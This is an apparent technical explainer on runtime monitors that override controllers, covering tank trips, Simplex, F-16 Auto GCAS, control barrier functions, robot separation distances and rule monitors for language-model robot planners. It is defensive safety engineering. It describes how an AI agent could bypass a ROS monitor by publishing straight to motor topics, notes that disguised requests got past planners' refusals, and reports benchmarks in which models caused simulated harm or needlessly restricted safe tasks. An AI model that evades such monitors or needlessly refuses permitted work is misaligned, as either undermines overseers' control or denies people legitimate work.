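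A one-way connection can send the safety system's level measurement to the normal controls without letting anything back. The agent can compare this measurement with the ordinary gauge's, and the controls can raise an alarm if the two readings differ. An agent could also search the maintenance records for repeated faults. At Buncefield, a search of the shift logs and service reports might have shown the operations manager that the gauge was sticking about once a week.

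An agent, or the people who design its task, may also be tempted to use a reliable trip as the normal way to stop. The supervisors at Buncefield controlled filling by waiting for alarms, and an agent whose goal is to fill the vessel as full as possible could do the same. Suppose the sensor channel from the earlier calculation, with a PFD of 0.0088, protects a vessel whose normal controls fail once in ten years. Counting only that channel's failures, an overflow would occur about once in 1,100 years. If the agent instead relies on the trip to end a batch every week, the PFD formula no longer applies, because the next batch after any dangerous failure will overflow. Overflows then happen as often as the channel fails, about once in 57 years.

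The agent should stop each batch well below the trip point, and the plant should count any trip as a failure of the normal controls, even if nothing spilled.

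## Runtime monitors that override a controller in aircraft and robots

Closing the feed valve keeps a vessel from overfilling, but an aircraft in flight can't simply stop, and a fast robot arm that loses power may coast into someone. These machines need a safeguard that can steer or brake as well as shut down. Engineers use a runtime monitor, a program that checks a system's state or proposed actions against rules while the system runs, and let it replace dangerous commands with safer ones.

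Aerospace engineers call the use of monitors that can override a controller run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter between a controller and the machine. The filter receives the machine's state and the requested command, and passes the command on unchanged unless it would lead to danger. The filter does not depend on how the controller reached its decision, so the controller can be a pilot, a neural network or an AI agent.

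### The Simplex arrangement

In Simplex, the oldest common design, a capable but unproven controller normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state and hands control to a simple, trusted controller while that controller can still recover. The trusted controller can do little except keep the machine safe. According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, Lui Sha applied the idea to aircraft in 2001 and described it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

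Simplex is attractive because nobody can test a complex controller thoroughly enough. In commercial aviation, the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would take more than 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. With Simplex, engineers concentrate the proof on the much simpler decision module and trusted controller. They also don't have to repeat the proof when they change the complex controller, which matters for AI models that developers replace every few months. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the filter adds confidence, but engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller itself.

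*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The trusted controller and the decision module must also run in every control cycle, so if all three share a computer and it freezes, the protection stops working.

### Why the switch must come early

A state can be harmless now and still lead inevitably to an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and no brakes can prevent that. The decision module therefore has to act before the machine crosses a limit. It must keep the machine in the recoverable set, the states from which the trusted controller can keep it within its limits from then on.

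For a cart rolling towards a wall, the trusted controller applies the brakes fully. A cart travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 2 metres per second, with braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre. Its state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away.

Switching at exactly 1 metre would still be too late, because the decision module checks the state only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the unproven controller can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared between checks, the cart could be 0.21 metres closer and moving at 2.2 metres per second by the next check. It would then need 1.21 metres to stop, so the module must switch to braking if the wall is less than 1.42 metres away. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes the general test, which checks whether the machine would stay safe if the complex controller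 acted for one more interval and the trusted controller then took over.

Designers can compute the recoverable set in advance or test each state as it arises. Computing it in advance leaves less to do during operation, but for a complicated machine this may be impossible, or may produce a set much smaller than the true one. A set that is too small is safe, but it causes the monitor to override the main controller more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this in mobile robots by switching between several trusted controllers, each with its own recoverable set. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

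The alternative is to simulate the recovery repeatedly during operation, to check whether the trusted controller could still bring the machine to safety from its next state. This handles changing surroundings better, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

Simulation can also reduce the need to trust the backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks the backup controller's plans as the machine runs, so nobody has to prove that controller safe beforehand. If the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the machine can follow the last one that passed. The researchers proved that this design prevents collisions among simulated F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

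The module also needs a rule for handing control back. If it does so as soon as the state looks safe, the unproven controller may drive the machine straight back to the limit, and control can switch back and forth. This switching, called chatter, wears out equipment. Designers can instead keep the recovery action active until the machine meets a separate release condition, or until a person resets it, as the guidance written after Buncefield requires for tank trips.

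### The ground-collision system on the F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic voice warning to pull up and his instructor's shouts over the radio to recover both needed a conscious pilot to act on them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which did not, then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

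Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the unproven controller. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, using navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map. If that path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain, Auto GCAS takes control. It always performs the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and releases control as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the ground. A fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify than one computed for each emergency, and pilots recognize it from their training.

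The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive at the ground, so a cautious system would interrupt them constantly. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

To decide when an intervention counts as a nuisance, researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured how many seconds remained before even an immediate recovery would have scraped the ground, and used the results to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that remaining, the intervention is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 900 feet a second, roughly the rate of the Arizona dive, 1.5 seconds is 1,350 feet.

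Other rules limit false interventions according to the situation. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when its nose is at too steep an angle to the airflow. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or turn the system off. Giving pilots an off switch is defensible because they are also responsible for the aircraft and may know that the system is wrong, for instance about the aircraft's position. That justification does not extend to an AI agent, and in most of the safeguards described so far, an off switch that the unproven controller can reach would be a serious flaw.

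The right balance also depends on how much harm a false block does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a passenger because a needless reopening does almost no harm.

Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the US Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of its Israeli division repeated those figures when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL), gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably an older count. The system is also on the F-35, and the US Navy plans to install it on two more aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's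 *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

All these counts come from the system's developers and include only successes, not false recoveries or crashes that happened with the system on board. The estimate that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground also comes from a developer, AFRL. Still, the evidence is unusually good for a safeguard of this kind. Crashes of that type caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and in a case like the Arizona dive it is hard to see what else would have saved the pilot in time.

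### What ASTM F3269 asks of a design

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, turns this approach into a voluntary standard. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones whose makers want to use software that they cannot certify in the usual way, including machine learning. The standard calls such software the complex function and surrounds it with four other parts:

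| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other parts use it |
| Safety monitor | Compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits and selects which controller to use |
| Switch | Passes on the selected controller's output |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state |

All four must be "assured", which means the designer has enough evidence that they work. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines how much evidence is enough. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain that if the complex function does a job whose failure could be catastrophic, the surrounding parts must meet the level of assurance that job requires.

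The standard separates the limit the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For example, a drone that needs 60 metres to turn around should have its threshold at least 60 metres inside its boundary. If the drone crosses the boundary, the standard treats this as a failure of the whole protective system, whatever the complex function did.

Designers must also establish which conditions the system covers. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, every condition in which the complex function operates needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or prohibit flight in those conditions. The same rule is useful for AI agents. A monitor on a chemical reactor might detect a runaway reaction perfectly, but if no available valve or coolant can stop the reaction by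 then, the system does not cover that condition and the agent should not be able to enter it.

The monitor should also be separate from the software it checks. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that if the two are in one unit, the designer must either bring the whole unit up to the monitor's level of assurance, which is expensive, or accept the software's lower level for the monitor. Any program that prepares data for the monitor, including one shared with the software being checked, needs as much assurance as the monitor.

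A system with several monitors needs a rule for which one takes priority when they conflict. For example, a drone may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a NASA system that deals with the most critical threat first, as a human pilot would, so it would pull up even if that meant leaving the permitted area. A single combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both problems, but it is more expensive to build and harder to verify.

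### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the unproven controller completely, which can be abrupt, like a car that protects its driver only by braking hard. Control barrier functions intervene more gently, limiting a command more and more as danger approaches.

The designer chooses a function h(x), where x is the state of the machine. The value is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, so it acts as a safety margin. The filter allows an action only if

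dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The rule lets the margin shrink no faster than a rate proportional to what is left. At zero, the margin can't shrink any further, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one.

The first example is a cart whose speed the controller can set instantly. Let h be its distance from the wall. The distance shrinks at the cart's speed v, so dh/dt is −v, and the rule becomes v ≤ αh. If α is 0.5 per second, the cart may travel at up to 1 metre a second when it is 2 metres from the wall, and at up to 0.1 metres a second when it is 20 centimetres away. A cart that obeys the rule slows as it approaches the wall and never hits it.

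Real carts can't change speed instantly, so distance alone is a poor margin. A better choice is the distance left over after full braking:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the wall and a is the maximum braking rate. If u is the acceleration that the controller requests, with negative values for braking, then dh/dt is −v(1 + u/a). Putting this into the rule and rearranging gives the highest acceleration that the filter will allow:

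u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

The table applies this to the earlier cart, which travels at 2 metres a second and can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. The value of α is 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | +2: it may speed up |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0: it may hold its speed |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1: it must brake at half strength |
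| 1 m | 0 m | −2: it must brake fully |
| 0.9 m | −0.1 m | −2.1: more than the brakes can deliver |

If the controller requests an acceleration of 2 when the cart is 3 metres from the wall, the filter changes it to 0, the closest allowable value. With a larger α, the filter would intervene later and more sharply. If α were 2, the cart could still hold its speed at 2 metres.

The last row shows why choosing h is the difficult part. If the designer had used plain distance, the margin at 0.9 metres would still be positive even though a collision was already certain. Finding a good function takes a line of algebra for a cart but can be a research project for a walking robot or an aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe set the main challenge of the method.

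Specialists also disagree about which filters cause chatter. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with Simplex switching and expect barrier functions to eliminate it, whereas Jäger and colleagues list it as a drawback of filters that recalculate the best command as they run. A designer should test for it with either method.

### Keeping a robot away from people

Industrial robots often use a simpler rule based on distance. A scanner or camera measures how far the nearest person is from the robot, and the robot slows or stops if the distance is less than the minimum. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The minimum must be long enough for the robot to stop before contact, even if the person keeps walking towards it:

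required distance = human travel + robot travel during reaction + robot stopping distance + intrusion allowance + uncertainty in the person's position + uncertainty in the robot's position

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the speed usually assumed when the system does not measure it, and the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre a second. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then slows steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

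| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| Robot travel during reaction | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Robot stopping distance | ½ × 1 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | Assumed | 0.10 m |
| Uncertainty in the person's position | Assumed | 0.10 m |
| Uncertainty in the robot's position | Assumed | 0.02 m |
| **Required distance** | | **1.11 m** |

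The intrusion allowance covers the part of a body, such as an outstretched hand, that can cross into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

More than half of the required distance comes from the person's movement, so the time the robot takes to stop matters more than the distance it covers while stopping. If the robot moved at 2 metres a second and braked at the same rate as before, it would take 0.6 seconds to stop, and the required distance would rise to 2.14 metres. At 0.25 metres a second, the required distance would be about 0.53 metres. A robot can therefore keep working as someone approaches if it slows down in time.

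Delay has an even larger effect. Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to the required separation, because the person and the robot are both moving. A language model that took 5 seconds to decide whether to stop would add 13 metres, which is more space than most robot cells have. The model can still plan the robot's work, but a much faster system has to decide when to stop the robot.

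Speed and separation monitoring is now part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO, the international standards body, published the rule in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated the specification's material into its second part, which covers complete robot installations.

### When the monitor is wrong about the state

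Each of these methods guarantees that the machine can still be saved if it is at a given position and speed. If the monitor has the wrong position or speed, it can follow its rule perfectly and still allow a crash.

A small error is enough to make the cart hit the wall. Suppose the cart approaches at 2 metres a second, and the monitor orders full braking 1 metre from the wall, which it calculates is the last safe point. The table gives the speed at which the cart would hit the wall if one thing were wrong.

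| Error | Braking distance missing | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0 m/s |
| Distance reads 5 cm too long | 0.05 m | 0.4 m/s |
| Speed reads 10% too low | 0.19 m | 0.9 m/s |
| Readings are 0.2 seconds old | 0.40 m | 1.3 m/s |
| Distance reads 50 cm too long | 0.50 m | 1.4 m/s |
| Slippery floor halves the braking | 1.00 m | 1.4 m/s |

With full brakes, the impact speed is √(2ad), where a is the deceleration and d is the missing stopping distance, so even a small distance error makes a noticeable difference to the speed. A barrier function does not prevent this, because if its distance reading is 50 centimetres too long, the margin it calculates stays at zero or above right up to the collision.

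The slippery floor causes an error in the model of the machine, not in the measurement of its state. Engineers can handle this well by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range, such as any floor that allows at least half the normal braking. The cart then brakes earlier, based on a stopping distance of 2 metres.

Engineers can treat measurement errors in the same way if they know how large the errors can be. If the distance reading might be 5 centimetres too long and 0.1 seconds old, the cart should begin braking at a reading of 1.25 metres instead of 1. The two uncertainty terms in the robot formula serve the same purpose. The guarantee then holds only if the error stays below a stated limit, which engineers can check. The sensor's maker shows that the error stays below the limit, and the monitor's designer shows that the machine is safe under that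 condition.

Sensor error is hard to handle when it has no credible limit. A laser scanner may locate a brick wall to within 2 centimetres but miss a glass door completely. A camera system based on a neural network may place most people accurately but fail to detect someone crouching behind a box. If the monitor's estimate omits a person, the separation formula has no distance to check, so adding 10 centimetres to the required separation does not help.

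A high success rate can also mislead. If a camera system updates the person's position ten times a second and the error stays within its limit in 99.9% of updates, about 36 updates an hour still exceed the limit. Isolated errors may do little harm, since the next reading corrects each one a tenth of a second later. But someone the network fails to recognize in one image is likely to look much the same in the next, so errors may occur in several updates in a row. Engineers should therefore measure how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

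One possible remedy is to have the network estimate its own uncertainty and to widen the margin when that uncertainty is high. *GURU* (2026) calls such estimates necessary but not sufficient. Citing earlier research, it warns that they become less reliable when conditions differ from those in the training data, which is when an independent check matters most. A network can report low uncertainty about an unfamiliar scene and still be wrong. Running a second copy of the network would not help much, since identical software tends to fail in the same ways.

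If the navigation system failed and reported the aircraft as upside down, an Auto GCAS recovery could roll it over and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore added checks that confirm each component is still sending its regular signal and reject values outside a reasonable range. If a supporting system has failed, Auto GCAS does not act.

That choice makes sense with a pilot on board, because a false recovery could cause a crash and the pilot is probably still in control. When an AI agent runs a robot or plant alone, a monitor that does nothing leaves the agent unsupervised. In that case, the monitor should usually respond to missing or inconsistent data by slowing the equipment, stopping it or moving it to another safe state.

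F3269 calls for the input manager to run a stronger test, dynamic consistency, which works like the expected-movement check for a filling tank. When the cart's measured wheel speed is 2 metres a second, its measured distance to the wall should fall by 20 centimetres every 0.1 seconds. The test would not catch a scanner that misses the glass door and accurately measures the distance to the wall behind it.

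For that, the cart needs a sensor that works differently, such as an ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass, or a bumper switch that cuts the motor on contact. A bumper acts late, so the cart must move slowly enough for contact to be harmless, but it works even if no one recognized the obstacle first.

AFRL describes Auto GCAS as relying on GPS and a digital terrain database, so its information about the ground ahead is largely stored in advance. It will not pull up for an obstacle missing from the database. This limitation is reasonable for an aircraft because terrain rarely changes, but the same design would suit a robot poorly in a laboratory where people move the benches.

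### Monitors attached to ROS robots

Many research and commercial robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of software tools. A ROS robot runs many separate programs, called nodes, which exchange messages on named channels, called topics. A camera node might publish the robot's position, a planning node might read it and publish a speed, and a motor node might run the motors at that speed.

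This structure makes a monitor easy to add, since a new node can read existing topics without any change to the planner. But a monitor that only reads topics can raise an alarm, not block a command. To block commands, it has to sit between the planner and the motor node. The planner publishes its requested speed on one topic, the monitor checks it, and the motor node accepts speeds only from a second topic that the monitor controls.

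In a default ROS setup, any node on the network can publish on any topic, so an AI agent that runs code could bypass the monitor and send a speed directly to the motor node. Engineers can prevent this by using the access controls in ROS 2, the current version, to limit which nodes can publish, or by putting the check inside the motor controller. As with a safety controller, they should then test the safeguard by trying to get around it.

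The monitor can also crash, so the motor node should stop the robot if no approved command arrives within a short time. With a limit of 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre a second would travel 20 centimetres before it began to brake, and the separation distance has to include this. Engineers can test this by shutting down the monitor while the robot is moving slowly in an empty area.

If a monitor and the planner read the robot's position from the same ROS topic, an error in that position affects both, even if nobody can bypass the monitor. The monitor can instead take its distances directly from a safety-rated scanner, ideally one that is also wired to the motor's stop circuit so that a stop does not depend on ROS.

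A robot can also stay within its speed and distance limits while doing a task that makes no sense, such as carrying the wrong bottle to the wrong bench. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a high-level command would still let a car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Rule monitors for language-model planners work at a similar level. They still need fast speed and distance checks, because a sensible plan can send a robot into someone who has just stepped into its path.

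## Language-model robots checked by rule monitors

Researchers use simulated homes to test whether the language models that plan a robot's actions reliably take precautions on their own. If they did, the robot would not need a rule monitor. The simulation software can record whether each precaution came before or after the risky step. The tested models are vision-language models, which take in images as well as text.

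### Recognizing a hazard and acting on it

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 household tasks with 388 hazards. In one task, a robot has to put an apple on a plate, but the plate in the cabinet is stained. The robot should wipe the plate first. Wiping it afterwards counts as a failure, even though the final scene would look clean.

GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, even though its instructions included a general reminder to consider hazards. It took 81.5% of the precautions needed after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 16.7% of those needed before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out the later precautions from the text record of its past actions, while the earlier ones depend more on examining the scene.

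Asking the models to list hazards before planning had mixed effects. GPT-4o then took 44.8% of the earlier precautions but completed only 53.8% of the tasks, so its safe completion rate did not change. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed almost as many tasks as before, and its safe completion rate rose from 42.5% to 52.5%. Both models met more than 90% of the safety conditions when the researchers gave them the exact conditions, so their main weakness was noticing when a condition applied.

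*SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar gap in newer models. It tested hazards that depend on how objects are arranged, such as moving one object while another rests on it. GPT-5.4 completed 73% of these tasks but only 40% safely. It completed 93% of comparable tasks without such arrangements, and 65% safely. Stronger safety prompts helped some models but sometimes made them finish fewer tasks.

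The newest models often recognize a hazard when asked about it but still cause harm when they control the robot. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had twelve models control a simulated robot arm in 91 scenes where following the instruction would be dangerous, such as closing a microwave with a cat in the door's path. The only safe response was to decline. They also showed each model the same scenes and asked whether the instruction was risky.

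| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Declined when in control | Caused harm when in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

"Harm" here means that the simulated objects reached a dangerous arrangement. In the remaining runs, the robot failed at the task for some other reason.

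In 48.7% of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard in its notes. Claude Fable 5.2 more often noticed a danger but guarded against the wrong one. In one run, it carefully kept the arm clear of a baby but put medicine beside the baby. Telling the models to write out their reasoning before acting made almost no difference. Reminding them that the people and animals were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% of runs to 30.4%.

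The high scores in the table's first column may partly reflect a tendency to call everything risky, because Chang and colleagues asked that question only about dangerous scenes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also included safe scenes. The models it tested looked at images and chose a response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or adding safety constraints. Among single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly went ahead with only 4.6% of those that needed a safeguard, but it unnecessarily restricted 49.2% of the safe ones.

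Together these tests suggest that a model can be too cautious when someone asks it about safety and not cautious enough when it is performing a task. A rule monitor applies the same check before every action, and people set its strictness in advance.

### From an English rule to a blocked action

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) described an early software monitor of this kind, called the safety chip. A person writes a rule in English, and a language model translates it into linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must hold over time. An expert then checks the formula.

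Take the rule "never switch on the hob unless the pan is on it". The monitor needs two propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each step: *hob_on* and *pan_on_hob*. One translation is

G(hob_on → pan_on_hob)

The G means "at every step", and the arrow means "if the first is true, the second must be too". An expert might notice that this is stricter than the English, because it also forbids lifting the pan while the hob is on. A looser version restricts only the act of switching:

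G(switch_on_hob → pan_on_hob)

The table applies both versions to four actions that a model might propose in turn, starting with the hob off and the pan on the worktop.

| Proposed action | Pan on hob afterwards? | Hob on afterwards? | Strict version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on the hob | No | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |
| Put the pan on the hob | Yes | No | Allowed | Allowed |
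| Switch on the hob | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lift the pan off | No | Yes | Blocked | Allowed |

The safety chip converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states connected by permitted transitions. Before each action, it predicts how the action would change the propositions and looks for the matching transition. If there is none, or if it leads to a state from which the robot can no longer satisfy the rule, the chip blocks the action. It then sends the model the rule that the action would break, and the model proposes another action.

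The automaton also keeps track of earlier steps, because some rules depend on them. One rule in the experiments was "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it." In temporal logic this is G(fridge_open → F fridge_closed), where F means "now or at some later step". Opening the fridge doesn't break the rule, since the robot can still close it later. The chip therefore has to stop the robot from finishing while the fridge is open.

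Yang and colleagues tested the chip with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five rules each. With the rules only in its prompt, the model obeyed all of them in just 54% to 62% of runs. With the chip and expert-checked formulas, every run was safe and 98% succeeded. Without the expert check, the model mistranslated some rules, so only 84% of runs were safe in one set of tests and 94% in the other. On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules, every run with the chip was safe, compared with 34% with the prompt alone.

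These perfect scores rest on the assumption that the chip always has the correct truth value for each proposition. In simulation, it read these values from the simulator. On the Spot robot, they came from a scanned map of the room.

### How later guards write and enforce rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a simpler format than temporal logic, in which each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. A rule against spills, for example, applies when the agent is about to pour. It checks whether the target is on a list of things that can safely get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the agent if it isn't. Other responses are to ask the user, have the model reconsider, or run a preset action.

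Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of risky instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With them, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result does not show how the rules would handle unanticipated hazards. When a language model wrote the rules instead, they caught only 71% of the hazards. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) states that a filter can block only the violations that its model of the system can predict.

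RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), tries to reduce this problem by writing new rules for each scene. It starts with broad instructions such as "do not harm humans". A second language model uses the robot's map of nearby places and objects to turn these instructions into temporal-logic rules. An automaton then checks the planner's proposed plan against the rules, and if the plan breaks one, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that satisfies them all. The second model never receives the user's request, so a deceptive request cannot influence it directly.

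The researchers tested RoboGuard mainly on harmful requests, many of them disguised to get past the planner's own refusals. In simulation, the most effective disguise worked 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The robot still completed every safe task. The remaining failures came from the second model, which sometimes wrote the wrong rules. The automaton enforces whatever rules it receives, so its guarantee does not cover these mistakes.

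The kitchen robot in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) restricts what its language model can request. The model can name an object and set a few values, such as how long to pour, but it cannot choose the arm's path. Before any movement, software checks that the request is complete, that its values are within limits and that the named object is in the current scene. A motion planner then works out a path and replays it in a 3D model of the scene. The arm moves only if it can follow the whole path without a collision. Otherwise the language model receives a specific error, such as "TargetUnreachable", and can retry or ask the user.

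The robot succeeded in 72.5% of 40 pouring trials when it followed a fixed sequence of steps. A version that let the language model choose the order succeeded 47.5% of the time. Both versions had the same safety checks, so the comparison shows the value of a fixed sequence but not how many collisions the checks prevented.

Checks made before a movement can miss problems that develop during it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate software layer that approves each action, monitors the robot's data while it moves, and can interrupt the movement, undo a step or call a person. Its policies can vary by setting, so an action allowed in simulation may need approval near people. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorized actions. When conditions changed during execution, it reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%.

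Qin and colleagues also simulated guards in the style of RoboGuard. These guards blocked unauthorized actions before execution about as well as the new layer did, but they detected none of the violations during execution, while the new layer detected 61.3%. The comparison may somewhat understate what RoboGuard can do, since it checks new plans as its map changes.

Designers also have to decide what happens after a guard blocks an action. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticizes guards such as AgentSpec and the safety chip for aborting tasks instead of having the robot deal with the hazard and continue. This criticism is only partly fair, since the safety chip requests a new plan and AgentSpec can run a corrective action.

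The objection applies more strongly to the monitor in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026). After any violation, it halts the robot and rejects every later action, so that the planner cannot override the halt. But if the pan slipped off a lit hob, the monitor would reject a command to switch the hob off. As with a safety instrumented system, the designer needs to define the safe state (here, with the hob off) and provide a way to reach it that does not depend on the planner.

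### When the planner and the monitor share a map

All these guards depend on some source of information about the scene, and the planner often uses the same one.

| Guard | Where its picture of the world comes from | An error that could mislead both planner and guard |
|---|---|---|
| Safety chip | The simulator, or a scanned map on the real robot | Someone moves an object after the scan |
| AgentSpec | The agent's own state and planned action | The agent misidentifies an object |
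| RoboGuard | The robot's map of places and objects | The map omits a person |
| Runtime governance layer | Data from the robot as it runs | A faulty sensor supplies both |
| Kitchen robot | A 3D scene built from a depth camera | The scene puts an object in the wrong place |

Suppose the pan is on the worktop beside the hob, but the vision software places it 10 centimetres to the left, on the hob. The planner reads the map and proposes switching on the hob. The monitor checks the same map, where *pan_on_hob* is true, and allows the command. The hob then heats with nothing on it. The formula and the automaton are correct, but they guarantee safety only if the recorded state is right, just as a control barrier function depends on an accurate distance reading.

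The kitchen robot had an accident of this kind, its only failure in ten trials of moving fruit into a bowl. The arm collided with something as it reached for the fruit because the vision software had misjudged an object's position near the edge of the camera's view. The collision check used the same scene, so it could not catch the error.

RoboGuard has a similar weakness. In one test on a real robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard made no rule about them until the robot found someone. If the mapping software had missed that person, RoboGuard would not have added the rule. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that protecting the map requires separate safeguards.

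A second model does not solve this. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) says that using separate models for planning and judging reduces correlated errors. That is plausible for reasoning errors, but a wrong map misleads both models, just as a stuck gauge misleads every program that reads it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that monitors and planners may also share sensors or clocks, and asks researchers to state exactly what they assume to be independent.

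There are still good reasons to share a map. It costs less, because a single depth camera can locate every object in view, and it can cover more conditions than switches could. The simulated homes in the safety chip tests had about 105 objects each, which gives 10,920 possible statements of the form "this object is on that one", too many to fit a switch for each.

Simple sensors such as scales and limit switches also cannot detect what an object could be used for, and RoboGuard had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Sharing the map also ensures that the planner and the checker refer to the same object. If each built its own map, "cup B" might mean different cups, and the checker could approve a path to the wrong one.

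The results from Chang and colleagues also give some support for letting the monitor share the model's camera. Models misperceived the victim or hazard in only 8.7% of harmful runs. Much more often, they did not mention it or did not consider how their action would affect it. A monitor that used the same camera but always checked for the hazard could therefore prevent many of these failures.

Separate sensors make most sense for the few conditions where a mistake would be serious. A hob, for example, could have a scale under the heating ring. Many induction hobs already work similarly, heating only when they detect a suitable pan.

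Suppose that when there is no pan on the hob, the map wrongly shows one 5% of the time and the scale wrongly registers one 1% of the time. If the errors are independent and the hob heats only when both detect a pan, it will heat without one in 1 in 2,000 attempts. Two monitors that read the same map would still both be wrong in 1 in 20. If the map and the scale miss a pan that is there at the same rates, adding the scale raises the share of safe attempts blocked from 5% to about 6%.

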